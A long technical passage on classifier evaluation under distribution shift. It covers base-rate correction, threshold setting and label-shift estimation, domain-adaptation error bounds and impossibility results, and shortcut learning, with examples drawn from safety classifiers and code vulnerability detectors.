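People who train vulnerability detectors often balance the classes on purpose. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, compared seven remedies for unequal classes, such as duplicating vulnerable functions or giving errors on them more weight. Some improved precision and others improved recall or F1, but none was best on every measure. We would expect roughly this result if the remedies mostly trade one kind of error for the other. Training on a balanced sample also produces scores that reflect a base rate of 50%, so they need correcting before they are read as probabilities.

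### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a missed harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Flagging an answer with probability p of being harmful is then worthwhile if 20p is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%. This threshold applies to scores corrected for the base rate, whatever that rate is. For the uncorrected scores of a classifier trained on balanced data, the threshold has to rise from 4.8% at a base rate of 50% to 83% at 1% and 98% at 0.1%. The higher thresholds reduce recall. Low precision is not always a mistake, since by this weighting it is right to flag an answer that is 95% likely to be harmless.

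A threshold chosen on an unrepresentative test set can perform very badly. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a safety classifier for Polish and evaluated it on a benchmark in which 97% of the texts are labelled "crime". Thresholds fitted to that benchmark flagged every safe text as crime. A program that flagged every text as crime, and as no other category, would score an F1 of 91.0 on the benchmark, pooled across categories.

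### Estimating the base rate without labels

The flagged share of the target cases, m, is easy to count. It consists of correct flags and false alarms:

m = πR + (1 − π)F

If R and F are known from the source, the only unknown is π:

π = (m − F) / (R − F)

If the error rates are the same as before and the classifier flags 10% of target cases, the base rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Epidemiologists have long used this formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct for imperfect medical tests. Researchers now also use it to correct the verdicts of language models that judge other models' answers, as in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

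Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of classes. Their confusion matrix C holds the probability, in the source, of each combination of verdict and true class. If μ lists the share of each verdict in the target, the class weights w solve Cw = μ. For a balanced source, the example becomes

0.45 w₁ + 0.025 w₂ = 0.10
0.05 w₁ + 0.475 w₂ = 0.90

The solution is w₁ = 0.118 for harmful cases and w₂ = 1.88 for harmless ones. Multiplying w₁ by the source base rate of 0.5 gives 5.9% again. The classifier needn't be accurate or calibrated for this to work, but every class in the target must also occur in the source, and the matrix must be invertible.

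With two classes, the matrix has no inverse when R equals F. The classifier then flags the same share of cases whatever the base rate, so the flags carry no information about the base rate. With more classes, the matrix also has no inverse if the classifier can't tell two kinds of harm apart, but one can still merge the two and estimate their combined share.

A small gap between R and F is nearly as bad, because the formula divides any sampling error by that gap. Among 1,000 target cases, a flagged share of 10% has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. Dividing by a gap of 0.85 raises that to 1.1 points. Judging by its accuracy, the CodeBERT detector that Ievtushenko and colleagues tested on unfamiliar projects flagged vulnerable functions only about three percentage points more often than repaired ones. Dividing by that gap would multiply the error about thirtyfold.

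*Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by pulling the weights towards 1, which stands for no shift. It penalises large departures from 1 when solving the equations, then multiplies the remaining departure by a factor λ between 0 and 1. In its image experiments with few target cases, partial weighting gave an accuracy at least 10% higher than either full weighting or none. The method introduces a bias towards the source base rate, which can be severe if the source is balanced and harm is rare. With λ = 0.5, the weight of 0.118 in the example becomes 0.559, which corresponds to a base rate of 28% instead of 5.9%.

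Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, which uses the scores instead of the verdicts. It is a form of expectation-maximisation, or EM:

1. Start with the source base rate.
2. Correct every target score to the current base rate with the odds formula.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new base rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the base rate stops changing.

For example, a classifier might give only two possible scores. In the balanced source, 94.7% of the cases it flags and 9.5% of the others are harmful, so those are its calibrated scores. If it flags 10% of the target, EM's estimate of the harmful share goes from 50% to 18.0%, 10.0%, 7.7% and 6.8%, and eventually settles at 5.9%, the same answer as before. EM has an advantage when a classifier gives a wider range of scores, because it can treat a score of 0.99 differently from one of 0.6.

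In the artificial data with a true share of 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. Part of the matrix's error probably arose because Saerens and colleagues filled it in from the training examples, on which a network makes fewer mistakes than on new ones. Held-out examples would have been fairer. EM depends on the classifier's calibration. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends recalibrating the classifier before using EM, and shows that temperature scaling, a common method, leaves a systematic bias in the average score. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes EM and the confusion matrix as the state of the art.

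Both methods work poorly when positive cases are very rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier in the example would flag 5.085% of cases, compared with 5% if no cases were harmful. Overestimating F by 0.1 percentage points would lower the estimated base rate by 0.12 points, which is more than the entire base rate. Reducing the standard error of F to 0.1 points takes about 47,500 labelled harmless cases.

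*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures such rare violations every day, using a language model to label a random sample of what users saw. If 0.1% of views violate a policy, a false positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Pinterest therefore tunes the model mainly to avoid false positives, and applies the correction above once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. It estimates R and F from human labels on cases sampled from current traffic, which is safer than relying on values from the source population but requires target labels.

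### When harmful cases look different

All of this assumes that R and F are the same in the target as in the source. New kinds of harm, or new kinds of vulnerability, break that assumption because the classifier may never have seen anything like them. Suppose recall falls to 60% and the classifier again flags 10% of cases. The true base rate is then (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 9.1%, but anyone who still uses the old recall will calculate 5.9%. For 10,000 cases, the two look like this:

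| | Calculated with the old recall | True |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 588 | 909 |
| Harmful, flagged | 529 | 545 |
| Harmful, missed | 59 | 364 |
| Harmless, flagged | 471 | 455 |
| Precision | 52.9% | 54.5% |

The classifier misses six times as many harmful cases as the calculation suggests. A moderator who reviews only the flagged cases would not notice this, because precision is slightly better than expected.

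Real recall can be much lower than 60%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that judged transaction agents' work and caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true share would be 29–56%. The paper treats this range as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it measured recall per pattern while the formula needs recall per conversation turn. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the base rate.

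Changes in the harmless cases bias the base rate estimate the other way. If the false positive rate rises to 8% while recall stays at 90%, a flagged share of 10% means a base rate of 2.4%, rather than the 5.9% estimated with the old false positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of deliberately difficult cases among their harmless sessions and kept attacks at 2%. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, so it would have been uncertain by a factor of three even if the base rate were known exactly.

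The flagged share can't show whether anything besides the base rate has changed, because any value between F and R fits some base rate. The full distribution of scores is more informative. Under label shift, it must be a mixture of the two classes' source distributions, so a cluster of scores that neither class used to produce would be a warning. But if the new harmful cases score just like harmless ones, the distribution still fits such a mixture, and finding those cases requires labels.

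### How rare are the positive cases?

Published base rates for vulnerable code depend heavily on who counted and how. The video library FFmpeg appears in three datasets. Guo and colleagues list 4,981 of its 9,769 functions as vulnerable in Devign (51%) and 213 of 5,763 in Lin2018 (3.7%). Security researchers labelled the Devign functions by hand, whereas the Lin2018 labels follow public vulnerability records, so the gap is partly due to different definitions of "vulnerable". In *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets*, Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) used entire codebases and found 85 known vulnerable functions among FFmpeg's 7,071 (1.2%).

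The Real-Vul dataset covers ten projects, and its test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others, so 0.12% are vulnerable. The true share could be higher, because some of the other functions surely have flaws that nobody has reported. It could also be lower, because the vulnerable functions come from fixes made over several years and were not all present at once. Guo and colleagues mention one vulnerable function in 500 (0.2%) as typical of C code by experienced developers, but they don't give a source.

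The best figures for chatbots come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among weekly users, the shares are 0.15% and 0.07%, so the base rate also depends on whether a classifier judges messages or people. Harmful traffic as a whole must be more common, because each figure covers only one category.

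The share of harmful cases in test sets is very different. *SafeRoute* (2025) lists the contents of several test sets that researchers commonly use for guard models, and *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces one with 32,460 samples, again balanced between safe and unsafe. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. The table shows the results of applying the classifier from the start of this section to some of these populations.

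| Population | Share of positive cases | Precision at 90% recall and 5% false positives | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg functions in Devign | 51% | 95% | Guo and colleagues |
| FFmpeg functions in Lin2018 | 3.7% | 41% | Guo and colleagues |
| FFmpeg functions in Real-Vul | 1.2% | 18% | Chakraborty and colleagues |
| Real-Vul test set | 0.12% | 2.1% | Chakraborty and colleagues |
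| HarmBench | 45% | 94% | *SafeRoute* |
| WildGuardMix prompts | 44% | 93% | *SafeRoute* |
| OpenAI Moderation test set | 31% | 89% | *SafeRoute* |
| ToxicChat | 7.1% | 58% | *SafeRoute* |
| ChatGPT messages, suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 0.9% | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT messages, psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.2% | OpenAI |

Balanced test sets measure recall with far fewer labels than random samples. At a base rate of 0.05%, someone would have to label two million random messages to find 1,000 positive ones. The formula can then give the precision for any base rate. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, calculates precision this way for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but even 1% is 20 times OpenAI's figure for suicidal messages.

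Small test sets can't measure small false positive rates. A classifier with no false alarms on 500 harmless cases has a measured precision of 100%, but its true false positive rate could easily be as high as 0.6%. With a base rate of 0.05% and 90% recall, its precision would then be 7%. Cunningham et al. (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that their safeguard against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) refuses 0.05% of production traffic, so its false positive rate can hardly be above 0.05%. Confirming a rate that low on a test set would take about 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

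## What can theory promise without labels from the new population?

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, and the correction for a changed base rate assumes label shift. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly when a vulnerability detector is used on another project, and nobody can check either one without target labels. Learning theorists have therefore looked for guarantees that don't depend on the kind of shift. The best known is an upper bound on the target error, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010).

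### The bound and its proof

Let H be the model class, meaning all the classifiers that training could produce, such as every linear classifier on CodeBERT's embeddings. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a classifier h on the source and the target, and ε_S(h, h′) for the share of source inputs on which h and h′ disagree. Then for every h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term is the source error. The second is half the divergence between the two input distributions, defined as

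d(S, T) = 2 max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|

where the maximum is over all pairs of classifiers in H. This divergence ignores any difference that no such pair can pick out. If two projects differ only in indentation, and no classifier in H depends on indentation, the divergence is zero. The third term, λ, is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

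1. If h is wrong about a target input, then either h* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of d, ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T).
3. If h and h* disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong. So ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ.

In the two-style example, the detector has a source error of 7.5%. Style B makes up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, so half the divergence is 40 points if H contains two classifiers that disagree on all of style B and none of style A. If the best classifier in H is rule 3, which errs on 5% of style A and 15% of style B, then λ is 6% + 10% = 16%. The bound is therefore 7.5% + 40% + 16% = 63.5%, while the true target error is 17.5%. Importance weighting gave exactly 17.5% because it used overlap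 and a stable P(Y | X), neither of which the bound assumes.

### Estimating the divergence

The source error requires only source labels, and the divergence requires no labels at all. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as for importance weights. If it is wrong on a share e of a sample with equal numbers of each, the estimate is

d ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

An error of 50% gives a divergence of 0, and perfect separation gives the maximum of 2.

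This estimate is too low for two reasons. First, training may not find the classifier in H that best separates the two populations. Second, the bound uses the best separation achievable by marking where two classifiers in H disagree, which can pick out more regions than a single classifier can. A valid guarantee would need an upper limit on d, which Ben-David and colleagues say is intractable to compute for linear classifiers. They estimated d on Amazon product reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With book or DVD reviews as the source and clothing reviews as the target, the divergence term alone was well above one half, so the bound put no useful limit on the target error. The divergence was still useful for ranking sources, since more distant sources led to higher target error.

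*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows what can go wrong when the divergence is considered alone. The task was to label the grammatical role of each word, with financial news as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. The researchers compared three ways of representing a word and its context. The third, structural correspondence learning, describes words by how often they occur with features common to both kinds of text.

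| Representation | Estimated divergence | Implied error in telling the populations apart | Source training loss | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million features | 1.796 | 5% | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of features | 0.223 | 44% | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 45% | 0.070 | 21.6% |

The random combinations made the two populations almost indistinguishable, but they also destroyed much of the information about grammar. We can detect this here from the higher source loss, but in other cases we can't detect it from anything we can measure.

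### The term that needs target labels

λ includes a target error, so measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those to estimate λ accurately would have no need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. In their review experiment they took λ to be negligible, since words of praise are much the same for every product.

That assumption is less safe for the classifiers discussed here. Suppose a company adds a clause to its content policy, as Sandoval and Topcu did in their experiment, and the clause changes the correct label of 10% of answers. The answers don't change, so the divergence is zero. But any classifier must get each relabelled answer wrong under one of the two policies, so λ is at least 10%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, makes the general point that no amount of matching the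 inputs can make the target error small if the best shared classifier is bad.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to other losses, for instance when a model predicts how severe a vulnerability is and the loss is the distance from the correct score. Their discrepancy distance is

disc(S, T) = max |L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′)|

where L_S(h, h′) is the average loss on the source when h′ supplies the correct answers. For ordinary classification errors this equals ½ d(S, T). Their bound replaces λ with terms that involve the best classifier for each population, h_S and h_T:

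L_T(h) ≤ L_T(h_T) + L_S(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + L_S(h_S, h_T)

This bound holds for symmetric losses that obey the triangle inequality, and it can be much tighter than the older one. If the two populations are identical and H contains a single classifier with a 10% error rate, the older bound is 30% and this one is 10%. Neither bound is always smaller, and finding h_T still requires target labels.

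Mansour and colleagues also proposed weighting the source examples to minimise the discrepancy. Lack of overlap limits this too. If 20% of target inputs fall in a region that contains no source examples, and two classifiers in H disagree throughout that region and nowhere else, no weighting can bring the discrepancy below 20 points. Style C in the first section would be such a region.

### Can a better algorithm avoid the problem?

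The bound applies to any classifier in H, including one trained without looking at the target. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that even an algorithm that also uses the unlabelled target inputs cannot be guaranteed to do well on the target unless both λ and the divergence are small, even under covariate shift.

They consider any algorithm that receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. A set of assumptions is sufficient if some such algorithm, given enough data, reliably comes close to the lowest target error of any classifier in H. The amount of data needed may depend on the accuracy wanted, but not on the particular populations.

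| Assumptions | Sufficient? |
|---|---|
| Small divergence and small λ | Yes, even without covariate shift |
| Covariate shift and small divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |

For any algorithm and any sample sizes, some populations satisfy the assumptions but give the algorithm at least an even chance of a target error of 50% or more.

The second row requires the VC dimension of H to be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The third row requires H to contain classifiers whose flagged regions are nested inside one another, as happens when one moves a threshold.

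A small example, adapted from theirs, proves the second row for thresholds. Inputs are whole numbers, and each classifier in H flags everything below some cut-off. The source contains the odd numbers from 1 to 199, all harmless. The target contains the even numbers from 2 to 200. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly as many odd numbers as even ones, so half the divergence is only one percentage point. Suppose the even numbers are either all harmful or all harmless. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no number occurs in both populations and so none can have two different labels. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so whatever label it gives an even number is wrong in one of them. Its target errors in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

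The measurable terms here are the source error, which is 0, and the divergence, which is close to 0. Only λ differs between the two cases. It is 0 if the even numbers are harmless and 100% if they are harmful.

The same problem arises with real code. Two software projects seldom share a function, so almost any labelling of the second project is consistent with covariate shift. This assumption rules out little unless we add that similar functions tend to have similar labels. Overlap in the strict sense doesn't help much either, because the even numbers could all have source probabilities so small that no realistic sample would contain one.

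For the third row, suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those from 0.85 to 0.95 are harmless and the rest are harmful. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.85, which gives a source error of 5% and passes every target input. Weighting the source examples to match the target moves the cut-off to 1, which flags every target input. Weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to 0 if the target inputs are harmful, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are harmless. The proof interleaves source and target points above 0.95, like odd and even numbers, so that both cases are consistent with covariate shift. λ is at most 10% in both cases, so we can't decide whether to use the weights just because λ is small.

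These are worst cases, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues accept that adaptation often works in practice. Stronger assumptions can make adaptation provably possible, but Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the total data required can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of their settings, most of that data can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

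### Matching features can make things worse

A common way to use the bound is to reduce its two measurable terms by training a network to produce features on which the source error is low and the two populations look alike. This usually involves adversarial training, which a later section covers. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source error is zero and the two populations' features are distributed identically, but the target error is 100%.

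| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs x | Evenly spread from −1 to 0 | Evenly spread from 1 to 2 |
| Positive cases | x above −½ | x below 1½ |
| Feature z | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| Distribution of z | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 |
| Positive cases in terms of z | z above ½ | z below ½ |

On the original inputs, a classifier that flags everything between −½ and 1½ makes no errors on either population. The features have exactly the same distribution in both populations, and flagging every z above ½ makes no errors on the source but misclassifies every target case. Any label assigned to a given z is right for one population and wrong for the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

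This doesn't contradict the bound, because creating the features raised λ from 0 to 100%. But an engineer without target labels would see only zero source error and zero divergence, exactly as if the method had worked. P(Y | X) was stable for the original inputs, in the sense that one rule fitted both populations, but the matching broke this. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also warns that learned features can be more predictive on the source than on the target, even where adaptation is possible.

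Zhao and colleagues also propose an upper bound without λ, consisting of the source error, a divergence, and the average difference between the two populations' labelling rules. Under covariate shift the last term is zero, and they conclude that a small source error and matching inputs are then enough. This can't be right for every model class, because the odd and even numbers are a counterexample that meets both conditions. The bound does hold if the labelling rules belong to H, but the rule in that example alternates between odd and even numbers, so it is not a threshold.

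### The limit set by the base rates

In the example above, half the cases are positive in both populations. When the base rates differ, matched features guarantee errors, and the proof is short. Suppose the features have the same distribution in both populations. Any classifier that uses only these features then flags the same share m of each. If π_S is the source base rate, the source error is at least |m − π_S|, because flagging too many or too few cases means getting at least that many wrong. Likewise, the target error is at least |m − π_T|. Therefore

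ε_S + ε_T ≥ |m − π_S| + |m − π_T| ≥ |π_S − π_T|

If half the source answers and 5% of the target answers are harmful, the classifier's source and target errors add up to at least 45 percentage points. A classifier with no source error must therefore have a target error of at least 45%.

The classifier in the first section, with 85% recall and a 5% false positive rate, had errors of 10% and 5.5% on populations with these base rates. Those errors add up to only 15.5 points, which was possible because the classifier flagged 45% of one population and 9% of the other. With matched features, it would have to flag the same share of both. Under label shift, the inputs should be distributed differently because the base rates differ, so a method that removes this difference also removes information about harm.

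The limit is weaker when the features match only roughly. If every classifier using these features flags shares of the two populations that differ by at most δ, the errors add up to at least |π_S − π_T| − δ. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result using the Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. With base rates of 50% and 5% and exactly matching features, their formula gives a minimum of only about 10 points, compared with 45 from the simple argument.

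They also tested the idea on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits, where the share of each digit varied between collections. As a network learned to match the features, its target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while its source accuracy kept improving. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when the class shares differ. The criticism is fair for safety classifiers, whose training sets are often balanced while their traffic is mostly harmless. One could first weight the source classes to match the target base rate, but that requires a good estimate of that rate.

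### How loose are the bounds for large networks?

So far we have treated the divergence as known, but in practice it comes from a sample. With m unlabelled inputs from each population and a VC dimension of D, Ben-David and colleagues add the following term to the bound, which then holds with probability 1 − δ:

4 √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

For linear classifiers on CodeBERT's embeddings, the VC dimension D is 769. With 10,000 functions from each project and δ = 1%, the term is about 4.9, or 490 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 200 million functions from each project. Fine-tuning the whole network would make the term far larger, because D would then depend on more than a hundred million parameters.

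In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 bounds of this general kind. None of the original papers had calculated its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contain a term that can't be estimated without target labels. Breitholtz and Johansson then tested four bounds on images of digits and chest X-rays, mixing datasets so that covariate shift and overlap held by design. All four bounds exceeded 100%.

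Changing how the bounds account for the network's complexity gave useful values. The method trains the network briefly on part of the data, continues on all of it, and calculates the bound on the part left out of the first stage. The complexity penalty then depends on how far the parameters move after the first stage, which is a short distance. Of the bounds that need no target labels, the tightest used importance weights, but it assumed that the weights were known exactly and that the largest was only about 11. This bound multiplies the complexity penalty by the largest weight, which would be huge for two software projects that a classifier can separate almost perfectly. The bound also covers the average of many slightly different networks, not the single network that is deployed.

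The theory also assumes labelled source data for the same task, but most of what CodeBERT has learned comes from pretraining on code without vulnerability labels. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) concludes that existing domain adaptation theory is insufficient for analysing the error of pretrained models.

### Newer measures of transfer

Some recent work measures the shift within each class instead of over all inputs. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) argues that a small input divergence doesn't ensure transfer when class shares differ, and proposes comparing the joint distributions of inputs and labels. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives a bound with separate terms for the two kinds of change:

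target risk ≤ source risk + Σ |π_T(c) − π_S(c)| R_S(c) + K Σ π_T(c) W(c)

Here π(c) is the share of class c, and R_S(c) is the source risk within that class. W(c) is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target cases of class c, which is the smallest average distance the source cases would have to move to match the distribution of the target cases. The constant K limits how quickly the loss can change with the input.

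For the safety classifier whose base rate falls from 50% to 5%, the source error is 10%. The second term is 0.45 × 15% + 0.45 × 5% = 9%, and the third is zero under pure label shift. The bound is therefore 19%, compared with a true target error of 5.5%. The older bound would be at least 46%, because the change in the flagged share alone adds 36 points to the source error. But W(c) compares cases of the same class, so we need target labels to check that it is zero.

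Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, take a different approach. The older divergence considers every pair of classifiers in H, although we usually care about one particular classifier h. They therefore keep h fixed and train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with h on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. The disagreement discrepancy is the difference

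Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)

If the critic h′ were always correct, this would be exactly the increase in h's error. So if the true labelling rule produces no larger a discrepancy than the critic does, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′)

apart from sampling error. Because one measures the discrepancy of a single critic on held-out inputs, no term for the complexity of H is necessary. With 10,000 examples from each population and a 1% chance of failure, the allowance for sampling error is 3.4 points, instead of 490.

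Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on eleven image datasets, with linear critics that used the network's output scores. For networks trained without adversarial matching, the bound held in 98.9% of cases and was on average 15 points away from the true error. Four existing methods for estimating the error were closer, at 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated it in at least 70% of cases. For networks trained with adversarial matching, the bound held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this, because such training removes the differences that a critic relies on.

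Rosenfeld and Garg's condition on the true labelling rule can't be tested without target labels, because it is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. The example of the odd and even numbers violates it. A threshold that agrees with h on the odd numbers must agree with it on nearly all the even ones, so the discrepancy is at most one point even if h is wrong about the entire target. Rosenfeld and Garg reply that real labelling rules are not chosen to defeat a classifier, and that a simple rule on a network's features usually fits the target well. There is good evidence for this with images, but it is less plausible for vulnerabilities, where a function and its repaired version may differ by a single check. The CodeBERT detector that Ievtushenko and colleagues tested could barely distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions.

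The critic must also come close to the largest possible disagreement, or the bound will be too low. Researchers can't train a critic directly on a count of disagreements, because the count doesn't change smoothly with the critic's parameters, so they use a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even with unlimited data, the critic that scores best on the earlier substitutes, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can fall short of the largest disagreement. The paper proposes a substitute without this flaw, and training with it gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the image tests. Some of the earlier bounds were therefore lower than the method should have made them, though a larger discrepancy also loosens the bounds that already held.

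## Why do classifiers learn cues that fail elsewhere?

The bounds in the previous section limit how much accuracy a classifier can lose on a new population, but they don't explain why trained classifiers so often lose a lot. A common reason is that they rely on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the source population but not in the target.

Suppose a safety classifier judges prompts by two cues. One is the topic: whether the prompt mentions something dangerous agrees with the label 80% of the time everywhere. The other is the layout. In the source, most harmful prompts are one-line requests from a benchmark and most harmless ones are emails, so the layout agrees with the label 95% of the time. In the target, people write both kinds of prompt in both layouts, and the layout agrees with the label only 50% of the time. If half the prompts in each population are harmful and the two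 cues err independently within each class, the cases divide up like this:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 76% | 40% |
| Only the layout right | 19% | 10% |
| Only the topic right | 4% | 40% |
| Both cues wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Accuracy when following the layout | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy when following the topic | 80% | 80% |

When the layout and the topic suggest different labels in the source population, the layout is right in 19 cases out of 23. The best classifier for the source therefore always follows the layout, whatever the topic. In the new population its accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while a classifier that used only the topic would still be 80% accurate. More source data wouldn't help, because following the layout is the best rule in the source population.

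### Concept shift or covariate shift?

If the two cues are the classifier's only inputs, this is concept shift. A prompt whose layout suggests harm but whose topic doesn't has an 83% probability of being harmful in the source and a 20% probability in the target, so the same input should get a different label in each.

The mix of inputs changes too, since the cues agree on 77% of source prompts and 50% of target prompts. Correcting only for this change with importance weighting would give source prompts a weight of 0.65 where the cues agree and 2.17 where they disagree. Where they disagree, the odds would still be 19 to 4 that the layout indicates the correct label. The weighted source data would therefore give an estimated target accuracy of 91% for a classifier whose actual target accuracy is 50%.

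Now let the input be the whole text. A careful rater would give a particular prompt the same label wherever it came from, so P(Y | X) is stable and the shift is covariate shift. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* shows how both descriptions can be true. If z is a combination of cues, then

P(Y | z) = Σ P(Y | x) P(x) / Σ P(x)

where both sums run over all the texts x that have those cues. Each P(Y | x) can stay fixed while the average changes, because different texts become common.

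Treating the whole text as the input doesn't make the problem easier, because hardly any target text also occurs in the source. Without overlap, the source data may not show which cue is stable. In an example from the same paper, two cues range from −1 to 1, and the label depends only on whether the second is positive. The cues always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Either cue predicts the source labels perfectly, but a classifier that relied on the first would get every target case wrong. The prompts above are less extreme, since 5% of the source prompts are exceptions to the shortcut.

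### When the stable cue is perfect

In the example, the classifier relies on the layout because the topic is a noisier cue. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists this as one of the usual causes of shortcut learning. But classifiers also rely on shortcuts when a stable cue predicts the label perfectly, even though the best classifier for the source population would then also be the best for the target population.

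Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced this with a linear classifier, 1,000 training examples and 300 features. One feature was the label itself. Another, with values ten times as large, was a shortcut that agreed with the label in 90% of source examples and 10% of target examples. The other 298 were random noise. After training, the classifier labelled every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of target examples.

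The explanation involves the maximum-margin boundary, which also made the effect of Byrd and Lipton's importance weights fade. Training moves towards the smallest classifier weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut's values are large, a small weight on it is enough for the 90% of examples where it is right. The classifier can fit the remaining hundred or so by memorising their noise, which is different in new examples. Puli and colleagues prove that the trained classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue when the shortcut is large enough, it fails on few enough examples, and there are enough noise features. They propose losses that discourage very large margins, because a classifier with the same margin on every example could rely on the perfect cue alone in this setup.

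Which cues a classifier learns depends on how easily it can extract them, as well as how well they predict the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease "availability" and finds that image classifiers rely on more available cues to a greater extent than their predictive value justifies.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result for a small neural network. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input predicts it alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in typical cases but not in a minority of exceptions. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the typical cases by a large margin, they contribute little to the loss, so learning slows and the real rule stays suppressed. If the exceptions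 are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on typical cases and 0% on exceptions, even when there is enough data to learn the real rule without the shortcut present. If the exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut.

A classifier can pick up a project's naming habits from single words, but many vulnerabilities depend on a combination of features, such as a copy into a buffer without a length check. The next section covers shortcuts like naming habits in vulnerability data.

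### What a probe learns from two datasets

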